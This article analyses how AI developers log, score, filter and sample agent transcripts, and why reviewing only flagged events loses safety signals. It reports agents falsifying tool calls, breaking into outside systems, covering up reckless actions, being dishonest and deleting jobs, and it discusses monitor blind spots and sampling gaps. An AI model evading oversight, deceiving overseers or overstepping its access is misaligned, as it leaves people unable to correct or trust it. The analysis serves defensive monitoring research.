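# Does reviewing only flagged events lose safety signals in AI monitoring?

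## How AI activity is logged, scored and sent to human reviewers

AI developers monitor their models by recording what the models do and searching the records for signs of harm. The harm may start with a user, such as one who wants a chatbot's help with fraud, or with the model itself, when it takes an action nobody asked for. Other AI models do most of the searching because the records are far too long for people to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 and people read about 50.

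That is one transcript read for every one to two million produced. The few reviewers depend almost entirely on the systems that select transcripts for them, and they will not see what those systems leave out unless they search for it.

### What a log contains

A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one agent run. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, sending commands to other software and reading the results. The transcript of an ordinary conversation holds the user's messages and the model's replies. An agent's transcript is longer and holds the instructions, the text the model wrote, every tool call (a request to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page), the result of each call and, if the developer logs it, the model's reasoning. The reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is text that many current models write before they answer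 or act.

A developer can show a monitor all of this or only part. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which access to the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

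Logs can also be incomplete or inaccurate, and later stages cannot examine activity that was never logged. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed the transcripts. They estimated, according to Charnock and colleagues, that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing because the containers in which the agents ran had reset or shut down early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying their own tool calls, so the recorded commands did not match what the agents had done.

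### The path of one event

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a failing test. It opens a password file that it does not need for the fix, then uses one of the passwords to log in to a second machine.

The software that runs the agent logs both steps. The developer may then send every transcript to a monitor, or only a sample. Because the most capable monitors are expensive, developers often run cheap ones broadly and keep the strong ones for activity they consider risky. If this run falls outside the sample, it goes straight to storage without being read by a monitor.

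If the run is in the sample, a monitor scores it, usually a language model following a written instruction. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, prints a typical instruction. The monitor receives quotes from the agent's record, writes out its reasoning, and submits a one-sentence summary with a score from 0 to 100 for how suspicious the agent's behaviour is. The instruction includes a reminder that human attention is limited, so the monitor cannot flag every conversation. It also includes a rule that an agent is never suspicious merely for accessing information available to it, even sensitive information. Under that rule, opening the password file adds nothing to the score, which depends entirely on the login.

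The developer sets a threshold, and only transcripts that score above it are flagged. A transcript that scores 75 is flagged if the threshold is 70 but not if it is 80. A flag at this point means only that one model has marked the transcript for the next stage. Often, a second automated filter then rereads the flagged transcripts and drops those that look like false alarms. It may also summarise the rest before they reach a reviewer. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that because such filters can discard flagged transcripts, a high catch rate at the monitor does not guarantee that anybody reads what it caught.

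If the password run is still flagged after the second stage, a reviewer judges whether the login was concerning and decides what to do about it.

The transcript then stays in storage, and the developer can search it again for something else until it is deleted. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 stored transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had deleted its records after six months, the record of that incident would already have been gone.

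### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

The password run is an example of offline monitoring, in which the monitor and the reviewer examine an action after the agent has carried it out. Developers also use systems that intervene while an action is under way. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check live conversations for particular kinds of violation. These classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. While putting that classifier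 in place, Anthropic also ran monitors over finished transcripts from recent evaluations to look for escapes that had already happened.

A blocking classifier has to decide immediately, based on what the agent has done so far, and each false alarm interrupts someone's harmless work. A monitor that reads the finished transcript has more context and its false alarms don't interrupt anyone, but by then the action has taken effect. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after the review began. The pipeline worked in this case, but blocking would have been faster. Blocking is not a complete remedy either, because blocking monitors generally stop single actions and the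 agent can still look for another way around.

Both arrangements require choosing which events to show human reviewers. This choice matters most in offline monitoring, where the volume is largest and an event that isn't selected may never be noticed.

### Rare harms and the false alarms around them

Several rates help describe how well a monitor works. Suppose a developer logs 1,000,000 transcripts in a week, and 10 of them are harmful. The *base rate* is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, here 0.001%. *Coverage* is the share of transcripts that the monitor reads, here 100%. *Recall* is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags. At 90% recall, it flags 9 of the 10. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. At a rate of 1%, it flags about 10,000 harmless transcripts.

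| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that are in fact harmful, is 9 divided by 10,009, or about 0.09%. In general terms, and for full coverage:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

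When harm is rare enough, a monitor that flags 90% of harmful transcripts and only 1% of harmless ones still produces a review queue in which more than 99.9% of the items are false alarms, because harmless transcripts far outnumber harmful ones.

If the developer's staff can review 50 transcripts a week and draw them at random from the flags, they will see on average 50 × 9/10,009, or 0.045, harmful transcripts a week, which is about one every 22 weeks. The monitor still helps a great deal, because 50 random draws a week from the full million would turn up only about one every 2,000 weeks. But although the monitor's recall is 90%, *end-to-end recall*, the share of harmful transcripts that a human reviewer both sees and recognises, is at best 0.45% here.

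Even perfect recall would only raise the expected number of true positives found from 0.045 to 0.05. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.004% would help far more, because the monitor would then raise about 40 false flags alongside the 9 true ones, and the staff could read the entire queue within their budget of 50. A developer whose monitor is much less accurate has to cut the queue some other way, by raising the threshold, reading the highest scores first or adding a second stage. Any such filter can discard some of the nine true flags along with the ten thousand false ones.

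Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who probably had other duties. The site writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about 10 records, so about 20 of the million records relate to an intrusion. A detector that misses nothing and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 reaches a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, precision falls to 58%. If it still misses nothing but its false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system.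 He did not expect faster computers to help, because they would write more records without a matching rise in the number of intrusions.

How well this applies to AI depends on how rare harmful transcripts are, and the figure of 10 in a million is only an assumption. If there were 1,000 in the million and the monitor were the same, reviewing 50 randomly chosen flags a week would find about four of them, and the shortage of reviewers would matter much less. Harmful transcripts may also be clustered. If one faulty environment leads a hundred agents to do the same forbidden thing, a reviewer who catches one case can search the log for the other 99. Reviewers are least likely to find a harm that occurs in only one transcript among a great many ordinary ones.

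### Why more reviewers are only part of an answer

One response is to hire more reviewers. In the example, reading every flag would take a staff 200 times as large. People are also bad at spotting rare events, which is harder to fix with money.

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives one partial explanation, which is that searchers get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and start to answer too quickly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found the effect in trained searchers,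 including radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to eliminate it have had little success.

Reading a transcript takes longer than scanning an X-ray image, and the reviewer may have a note from the monitor about what looked wrong, which could well reduce the misses. On the other hand, harmful items are about ten times rarer in the example's queue than in the harder condition of the experiment. If the 30% miss rate applied to transcript review, reviewers who read all 10,009 flags would still miss two or three of the nine harmful transcripts. It is unknown whether the rate does apply. Pistillo and colleagues found public tests in which outsiders had planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what an AI monitor missed, but they found no comparable test of the human reviewers who check the monitor's flags.

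False alarms also weaken the response to real ones, a problem hospitals have the longest experience of. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care* cites research that found 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms to be false or clinically insignificant. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received written guidance. It counted a response as ineffective if the nurse silenced the alarm, ignored it, reacted late or switched it off without looking for the cause. Before the guidance 61.1% of responses were ineffective, and afterwards 53.06% were. These figures do not show that false alarms caused the ineffective responses, since heavy workload would have a similar effect, and the study relies on earlier work for the causal link.

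Axelsson also relied on evidence from other fields, in this case studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment with security staff. He took them to show that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. By that standard, reviewers would not trust a queue with a precision of 0.09%. A second stage that removes false alarms therefore helps to keep reviewers attentive as well as saving them time. That effect on attention is the strongest argument for showing people only a small, heavily filtered set of events.

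### Four kinds of loss

When people review only flagged events, what evidence of harm in the full log do they miss, and how much of it could a developer recover without asking people to read more? Reviewers can miss four different things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The most obvious loss occurs when a harmful event is logged but never reaches a reviewer. The password run would have worried anyone who read it in the log, but reviewers won't see it if it falls outside the sample, scores just under the threshold, or a second-stage filter removes it. These losses compound across stages. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts and the second stage keeps 80% of those, 72% reach the reviewers, who may then miss some themselves.

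A monitor that catches every harmful transcript can still miss harm that is visible only across many transcripts, each of which looks innocent. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example. To detect such harm, it summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account. Better recall on single transcripts would not help here, because none of them warrants a flag on its own.

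Monitors also miss some harms that nobody foresaw, because they score what their instructions describe, as the rule about sensitive files showed. Axelsson drew the same distinction in network security between signature detection, which looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, and anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual. Anomaly detection can in principle catch the unknown attacks that signature detection has difficulty with, but an attacker may slowly train the system to treat his activity as normal.

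Finally, reviewers who see only flagged transcripts can't tell how much the monitor misses. They see only the top row of the table, so they can work out the monitor's precision but not its recall, because they never see the harmful transcript in the bottom row. Developers try to estimate recall with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain the kind of action a misbehaving model might take, and count how many the monitor flags. GovAI cautions that these estimates are meaningful only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Reading a small sample of the unflagged transcripts doesn't reveal the monitor's recall either. In the example, 99.9999% of them are harmless. If the monitor had missed all ten harmful transcripts instead of one, 99.999% would still be harmless, and a person who read a thousand of them would almost certainly find nothing harmful in either case.

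## What thresholds and second-stage filters discard

Because losses compound from stage to stage, end-to-end recall is a product:

end-to-end recall = coverage × monitor's recall × second stage's recall × reviewers' recall

Coverage here means the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor reads. Each later term is the share of incoming harmful transcripts that a stage keeps.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 harmful transcripts in a year. The monitor reads 600 of them and flags 90% of those, or 540. The second stage keeps 80% of the 540, or 432, and the reviewers recognise 70% of what they see, or 302. No stage looks especially bad, but the company finds out about only 30% of the harmful transcripts. If the monitor flagged all 600 that it read, that share would rise to 34%. Running the existing monitor on all activity would raise it to 50%.

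A developer can't find the recall of the whole pipeline by testing each stage separately and multiplying the results, because the stages may miss the same transcripts or different ones. Suppose a monitor is tested on 100 harmful transcripts, 50 blatant and 50 subtle. It flags all the blatant ones and 30 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 80%. The second stage, tested alone, keeps 70 of the 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 56%. But if the second stage keeps every blatant transcript and 40% of the subtle ones, 62 transcripts get through both stages. If it keeps every subtle transcript and only 40% of the blatant ones, perhaps because they resemble a common false alarm, 50 get through. The reliable way to measure the pipeline's recall is to send harmful test transcripts through both stages and count how many come out.

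### Anthropic's two monitors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives test results for several stages of a real monitoring pipeline. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding and research, and two monitors, both running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, read parts of this internal traffic. The completion-only monitor receives only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The prompt-and-completion monitor also receives the instructions and other material the agent was responding to, and it rereads whatever the completion-only monitor has flagged.

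The completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. To estimate its recall, Anthropic used several sets of transcripts with known misbehaviour. One came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent tries to carry out a secret side task while doing an ordinary one. The monitor flagged 96% of those conversations, even though Anthropic had selected them for stealth and showed the monitor only the reasoning. It flagged 72% of a set of synthetic single completions, which Anthropic made by prompting a model without the usual refusals to play a misaligned character in high-stakes coding, infrastructure and alignment work.

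Some of the completions the monitor missed showed the agent considering a harmful action and then deciding against it. Those misses are less serious than a missed attack, though Anthropic says it would still like to catch the clear cases. If the monitor had an independent 72% chance of flagging each of three completions that revealed an agent's intentions, it would flag at least one about 98% of the time. The 72% is therefore probably too pessimistic for long agent runs, but it may be about right for a harmful intention that the agent reveals only once.

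Anthropic tested two versions of the prompt-and-completion monitor. The early version gave its verdict immediately, while the later one reasoned in writing first.

| What the monitor read | Flagged by early version | Flagged by later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| 69 runs of an internal test in which Mythos Preview completed a secret side task | 70% | 93% |
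| Hard cases from a benchmark for AI monitors | 90% | 87% |
| Attacks written by staff in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts showing reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did much better on secret side tasks, but it also flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the last row is close to a false positive rate. Lowering a threshold also catches more true cases and flags more harmless traffic. Since people can still read only the same number of transcripts, the second stage has to discard a larger share of the flags, which may include some of the additional true ones.

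The seven real transcripts are the most realistic test in the table. People had often noticed the behaviour without the pipeline's help, so the set isn't limited to what the monitor was already good at finding. The later version flagged one fewer than the early version, but seven transcripts are too few to show whether it is worse at finding real misbehaviour. Some deliberate evasion strategies went almost entirely undetected in testing.

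### From thousands of flags to a few dozen summaries

The second stage removes 95% of the prompt-and-completion monitor's flags. An automated tool then summarises the rest and selects the most concerning cases, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. People read about 50 transcripts a week in total, which may be higher than 30 because it includes cases from the completion-only monitor.

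The 95% cut is probably the smaller of the two reductions. Pistillo and colleagues report roughly 100,000 flags a week. Removing 95% of them would leave 5,000, and the pipeline would have to drop another 99% of those to reach 50. This rough calculation combines figures from different months, but it suggests that most transcripts that pass the filter still go unread. For end-to-end recall, choosing which of those transcripts to show a researcher counts as part of the second stage.

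Anthropic ran one simple test of this stage. It inserted the five attacks that staff had written for the internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the pipeline surfaced four. That is a rate of 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%, so five attacks are too few to tell whether the pipeline would miss most such attacks or almost none.

The test makes it unlikely that the pipeline loses nearly all such attacks, but it can't distinguish a pipeline that keeps a third of them from one that keeps almost all of them. With 80 successes out of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 71% to 87%. Both intervals also assume that the planted transcripts are a random sample of the attacks that matter, which is unlikely for five attacks written by people in a single exercise.

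It is also unclear which stage lost the missing transcript. The early version of the monitor had flagged only four of these five attacks, while the later version flagged all five. If the early version was running on the day of the test, the second stage may have kept every attack it received.

Anthropic did not run a similar test on flags from the completion-only monitor. It also regularly changes the second stage's filters without checking how the changes affect recall. For example, a new rule that removes a common false alarm about deleted temporary files might also remove reports of an agent deleting someone's work. Reviewers would see fewer false alarms and have no reason to suspect a problem. Anthropic could rerun a fixed set of planted transcripts after every change, which would take almost no human time because software can count how many reach the review queue. With only five transcripts,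 though, it would notice only a large drop in recall.

In Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

A filter that discards most of the true positives can still be worth using when people have time to read only 50 transcripts. In the earlier example, ten of a million transcripts are harmful, and the monitor raises 9 true flags and 10,000 false ones. The table below compares three second stages for this example, assuming reviewers read 50 transcripts drawn at random from the remaining flags. The 40% in the last row is an assumed figure for a filter that loses most true positives.

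| Second stage | True flags left | False flags left | Harmful transcripts among the 50 read | Share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.45% |
| Removes 95% of false flags, keeps 80% of true ones | 7.2 | 500 | 0.71 | 7% |
| Cuts false flags 185-fold, keeps 40% of true ones | 3.6 | 54 | 3.1 | 31% |

The harshest filter discards more than half of the true flags, but reviewers see over four times as many harmful transcripts as with the milder one. A developer that judged its second stage by recall alone would choose the wrong filter here. But the comparison assumes that all harmful transcripts matter equally and that the filter drops them more or less at random. thezvi considers random losses worrying but probably tolerable. He is more concerned that the losses might follow a predictable pattern, or that a model could trick the filter. Anthropic had already described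 one such pattern in April.

### Two deletions that reviewers never saw

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs (programs that people had started or queued) from a cluster of computers. Anthropic describes both deletions as inadvertent. The monitor flagged the exchanges in which they happened, but the second stage did not show either deletion to a researcher.

Anthropic says the second stage probably passed over the accidental deletions because it put too much emphasis on what the company calls high-risk pathways. The April assessment had six of these: deliberately poor work on safety research, targeted sabotage of that research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data, a model copying itself to outside servers, and a model running unmonitored inside the company. An accidental deletion doesn't fit any of them. Anthropic still calls the deletions clear violations of what the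 user intended and says it would like the pipeline to surface such cases.

The two stages therefore used different definitions of a concerning event. The two events that the second stage removed were false alarms if the aim was to find only the six pathways, but true positives if the aim was also to find cases where agents destroy people's work. A recall figure is meaningful only when reported with a definition of which events count as harmful. Tests built from deliberate attacks would not have revealed this difference between the stages.

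Something similar happened with a separate system that Anthropic uses to monitor models during training. Anthropic tested it on examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. In one case, the monitor detected that the model had tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, but described this as wasteful tool use, which made it seem harmless.

Losing the deletions matters partly because Anthropic uses what it learns from internal use to train its models. After early problems with Mythos Preview, it added training tasks that penalise destructive clean-up, destructive workarounds and going beyond the scope of a request. The worst behaviour it saw at that stage appeared when staff used the model in complex settings, and its prepared evaluations had not shown it. If the second stage filters out accidental damage, the people designing such training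 have fewer real cases to learn from.

The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions from the same deployment. In these incidents, Mythos Preview took reckless measures to get past an obstacle in a difficult task, and in rare cases early versions appeared to cover up what they had done. The pipeline also found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected, which is good evidence that it finds things people would miss. But the total number of instances is unknown, so any rate calculated from the pipeline's results may be too low. For example, Anthropic reports that, according to the pipeline, fewer than 0.0002% of completions involved dishonesty about such actions or attempts to make them harder to notice. If the pipeline finds only 30% of these cases, the upper limit rises to about 0.0007%. That is still very rare, but Anthropic has not measured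 the pipeline's recall, so the size of the correction is unknown.

### Can repeated attempts make up for low recall?

Anthropic argues that its monitoring can work without catching every harmful transcript. A model that tries to do something seriously harmful will probably try more than once, and detecting one attempt may be enough to start an investigation that finds the others.

Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is highest when *p* = 1/*n* and is then about 37% for large *n*. So even a model that chose the best *p* for attacking exactly once would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. Anthropic thinks a real model would do worse, because in tests Mythos Preview was poor at performing an action at a chosen low rate.

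If the pipeline catches each attack independently with probability *r*, its end-to-end recall, the chance that it catches at least one of *k* attacks is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. With a recall of 30%, that chance is 51% for two attacks, 83% for five and 97% for ten. On these assumptions, a pipeline that misses most individual attacks would probably still catch a model that kept attacking.

This argument is weak where it assumes that the pipeline's misses are independent. If a filter drops a whole category of behaviour, it will drop the tenth case for the same reason as the first. The two deletions fit this pattern, since the filter dropped both and Anthropic gives a single explanation for them. The argument therefore works better for random losses, such as a harmful action that falls outside a sample, than for losses caused by a filter's rules. It also doesn't apply to harm that can't be undone,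 and Anthropic accepts that offline monitoring is the wrong safeguard against such harm.

Anthropic extends the argument to traffic that the monitors don't cover. It doubts that Mythos Preview knows where the gaps are, so it treats them as a fixed reduction in recall rather than as places where the model could choose to hide. This is reasonable as long as the model doesn't know where they are. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences rely significantly on obscurity, and that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

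Even a transcript that reaches a researcher may not lead to action. Anthropic staff use an internal messaging system to report strange behaviour, then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to investigate a failure that is rare and has no clear path to a major incident. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned models, so the last term of the product, the reviewers' own recall, is also unmeasured.

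### What developers publish about their pipelines

GovAI argues that what Anthropic and OpenAI have published doesn't let outsiders judge how well offline monitoring works. It knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. The April report does contain one such result, the four transcripts out of five. A test that small hardly answers the criticism, because the pipeline could still be losing more than two-thirds of such attacks.

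OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects to this choice of test cases. Employees may notice only the obvious cases, not a representative range of misbehaviour, so the result may overstate how much the monitor catches. If employees reported only the ten most blatant of 100 harmful transcripts, a monitor that caught those ten and 20 of the other 90 would score 100% on OpenAI's measure, although its recall would be 30%. Pistillo and colleagues also infer from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts went on to further review. That figure indicates the reviewers' workload, but not how much harm remained in the other transcripts.

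GovAI makes five recommendations. It asks companies to report:

1. the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. the fraction of those that reviewers then escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

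The first three figures correspond closely to the terms of end-to-end recall. Item 1 measures coverage, item 2 measures the monitor and second stage together, and item 3 measures the reviewers. Their product would estimate end-to-end recall for the kinds of attack tested, provided that harmful activity is no more common in unmonitored traffic than elsewhere. The breakdown by deployment type helps check this by showing whether the riskiest uses are also the least monitored.

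Testing the filters takes less staff time than testing the reviewers. Software can count planted transcripts as they enter the review queue and remove them before anyone reads them, so a company could test its filters on thousands of examples. Testing reviewers means having them read planted transcripts, which uses up time the filters are meant to save. If five of the 50 transcripts a team reads each week are planted, the team loses a tenth of its capacity and needs 20 weeks to collect 100 results.

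Disclosure also carries a risk. Anthropic removed the details of its monitoring weaknesses from the public version of its April report so that they would not appear in searches or in the training data of future models. Overall recall figures would reveal little, but a precise breakdown of coverage might help a model find gaps in the monitoring, so a company could reasonably share that breakdown only with outside assessors under confidentiality.

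Neither company seems to have replied to GovAI directly, but Anthropic has since published more. Its August report listed coverage for each type of traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a security perspective. The second-stage results that thezvi describes partly address item 2. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its most advanced models. This raises coverage, but without more reviewers or better filters it also adds flags to a queue that people already could not read. Accounts of these changes include no measurement of how often reviewers recognise a planted attack.

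### What a yes-or-no flag throws away

If a pipeline with a threshold of 70 records only whether each transcript was flagged, a transcript that scored 69 looks the same afterwards as one that scored 3.

*RSI Control* (2026), a study of whether AI models can covertly sabotage the development of their successors, shows how much information can lie below the threshold. Three monitors scored transcripts of successful sabotage and of harmless runs. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run, was 0.88 to 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But with the threshold set to flag only 2% of harmless runs, the monitors caught just 56% to 81% of the attacks.

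The missed attacks scored in the upper part of the harmless range, just too low for any threshold strict enough to use in practice. If the monitor stores only yes-or-no flags, these attacks can't be told apart from the 98% of harmless runs that nobody will review. Storing the scores as well lets reviewers find them near the top of the unflagged runs.

At 50 million transcripts a week, a 2% false positive rate would produce about a million false flags, so a large developer would need a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold cannot catch more attacks than a looser one applied to the same scores, so even more attacks are likely to score just below it.

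Storing every transcript's score makes a later search much cheaper. Suppose a monitor has read a million transcripts and flagged the top 20,000, and the developer later gets a better but more expensive monitor. If most of the missed attacks are among the 80,000 transcripts with the next-highest scores, the developer can run the new monitor on just those. If it had stored only the flags, it would have to run the new monitor on all 980,000 unflagged transcripts, at more than twelve times the cost. The scores take up little space. A whole number from 0 to 100 fits in one byte, so the scores for 100 million transcripts would need about 100 megabytes, plus whatever is needed to link each score to its transcript.

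Scores also help explain why a monitor missed something. Anthropic published the share of test transcripts that its monitors flagged, but not how the missed ones scored. The 28% of synthetic completions that the completion-only monitor missed might have scored just below the threshold, in which case lowering it and improving the second stage could recover many of them. If they scored close to zero, the monitor failed to detect the problem and needs better instructions or a more capable model. A developer can also add up low scores from many transcripts, or use scores to decide which unflagged transcripts to audit.

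Scores from different monitors are not directly comparable, as the rise in Anthropic's flag rate from 0.3% to 1% suggests, so a developer needs to record which version produced each score. A serious harm may also get a low score if it falls outside the monitor's instructions.

The second stage's decisions are worth keeping for the same reasons. Anthropic could tell that the second stage had discarded the two deletions because the monitor's flags were still on record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes a separate incident in which an agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

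A single overall score could still have hidden the April deletions, because a filter that ranks transcripts by their connection to the six pathways would have put them near the bottom. With a separate score for each kind of concern, the deletions could have scored low for sabotage but high for violating the user's intent. A researcher who each week read even a few of the transcripts that scored highest for violating the user's intent might well have seen them.

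## What is missed when only a sample of activity is scored

A monitor can flag only the transcripts it reads. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful transcripts a year, the monitor never read 400 of them, a larger loss than at any later stage of the pipeline.

Activity can go unread for three reasons. If the developer never logged it, nobody can read it later. If the developer logged it but a random sample left it out, a later scan could still find it. If a rule excludes a whole category, such as one team's traffic or one kind of task, the monitor will never read that activity, even if the developer stored it.

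A random sample also makes it possible to estimate the total number of cases, which an exclusion rule doesn't. If a monitor reads a random 25% of the traffic and finds three cases of some behaviour, there are probably about 12 in total, plus any that it read but failed to recognise. If it skips a category, the three cases it finds elsewhere can't be used to estimate how many that category contains.

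### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic samples by the call, which is a single request to the model together with its reply. An agent's run is usually made up of many calls. The rates also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent by carrying out its commands and returning the results. For most of its internal users, Anthropic gave these rates in April 2026:

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
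|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion-only | All |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% |
| Calls in which the agent uses a tool to act, from the most common scaffolds | Prompt-and-completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt-and-completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional draw | Prompt-and-completion | 0.02% |
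| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt-and-completion | All |

The August report, as thezvi quotes it, repeats these rates but adds that Anthropic does not consistently apply the 0.02% sampling rate and excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic.

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because the completion-only monitor reads only what the agent wrote. If an agent opens a file containing a hidden malicious instruction and obeys it with an ordinary-looking command, that monitor may find nothing wrong. The prompt-and-completion monitor can also read the file, but it reviews only a quarter of such calls.

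### How a low rate can cover a long run

If a monitor reads each call with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that it reads at least one of *k* eligible calls in a run is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

At a sampling rate of 25%, a run with ten eligible calls has a 94% chance of having at least one read. At 0.2%, even a run with 100 eligible calls has an 18% chance.

| Share of calls read | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
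|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A longer run is more likely to be sampled only if the developer draws calls separately. If it drew whole runs at 25%, a run of 100 calls would have the same 25% chance as a run of one. Calls in which the agent takes no action are ineligible, so they don't raise the chance either. At the 25% rate, a run of ten calls in which the agent acts only twice has a 44% chance of having at least one call read.

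Reading one call can reveal much more than one step, because each call normally sends the model the record of the run so far. Suppose a run has ten eligible calls, each with a 25% chance of being scored. If the agent does something harmful in the first call, the harm appears in all ten, and the chance that at least one of them is scored is 94%. If the agent does it in the last call, the chance is 25%. The average over all ten positions is 72%. Coverage is therefore lowest for harm in the final step and for harm in an early step that the scaffold later replaces with a summary to save space.

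A monitor that reads a late call must also find the harmful step in a long text. Anthropic tested this by adding harmless material to the hard cases from a benchmark for AI monitors. With 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) of harmless transcript in front, the catch rate of the later prompt-and-completion monitor fell from 87% to 63%. With the same amount both before and after, it fell to 32%. Anthropic considers the last test less like its own setup, in which the monitor runs many times on a single transcript. That is a fair point for traffic it samples at 25%. At 0.2%, the monitor will usually read a run once or not at all, so the 32% figure may be more relevant for long runs.

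Overall, the more capable monitor seems to cover a moderate share of activity on the common scaffolds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security commentary, puts that share at roughly half of all tokens those scaffolds process.

### Traffic that a rule leaves out

In April, Anthropic's offline monitoring left out reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) and most evaluations. Training had its own monitors, but Anthropic warned that they might not reliably catch rare reckless behaviour. Anthropic logged all the training transcripts and most of the evaluation transcripts, so staff could search them later unless the logs had been tampered with.

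thezvi objects to another exclusion, which covers steps where the model uses no tools. The reasoning behind it is that such a step can't do any damage, but a model could use it to plan or to persuade the user of something. He would give every output at least a small random chance of being read. The objection applies to the 25% stream. It has less force against the pipeline as a whole, since the completion-only monitor is meant to read the reasoning from common scaffolds whether or not a tool is involved.

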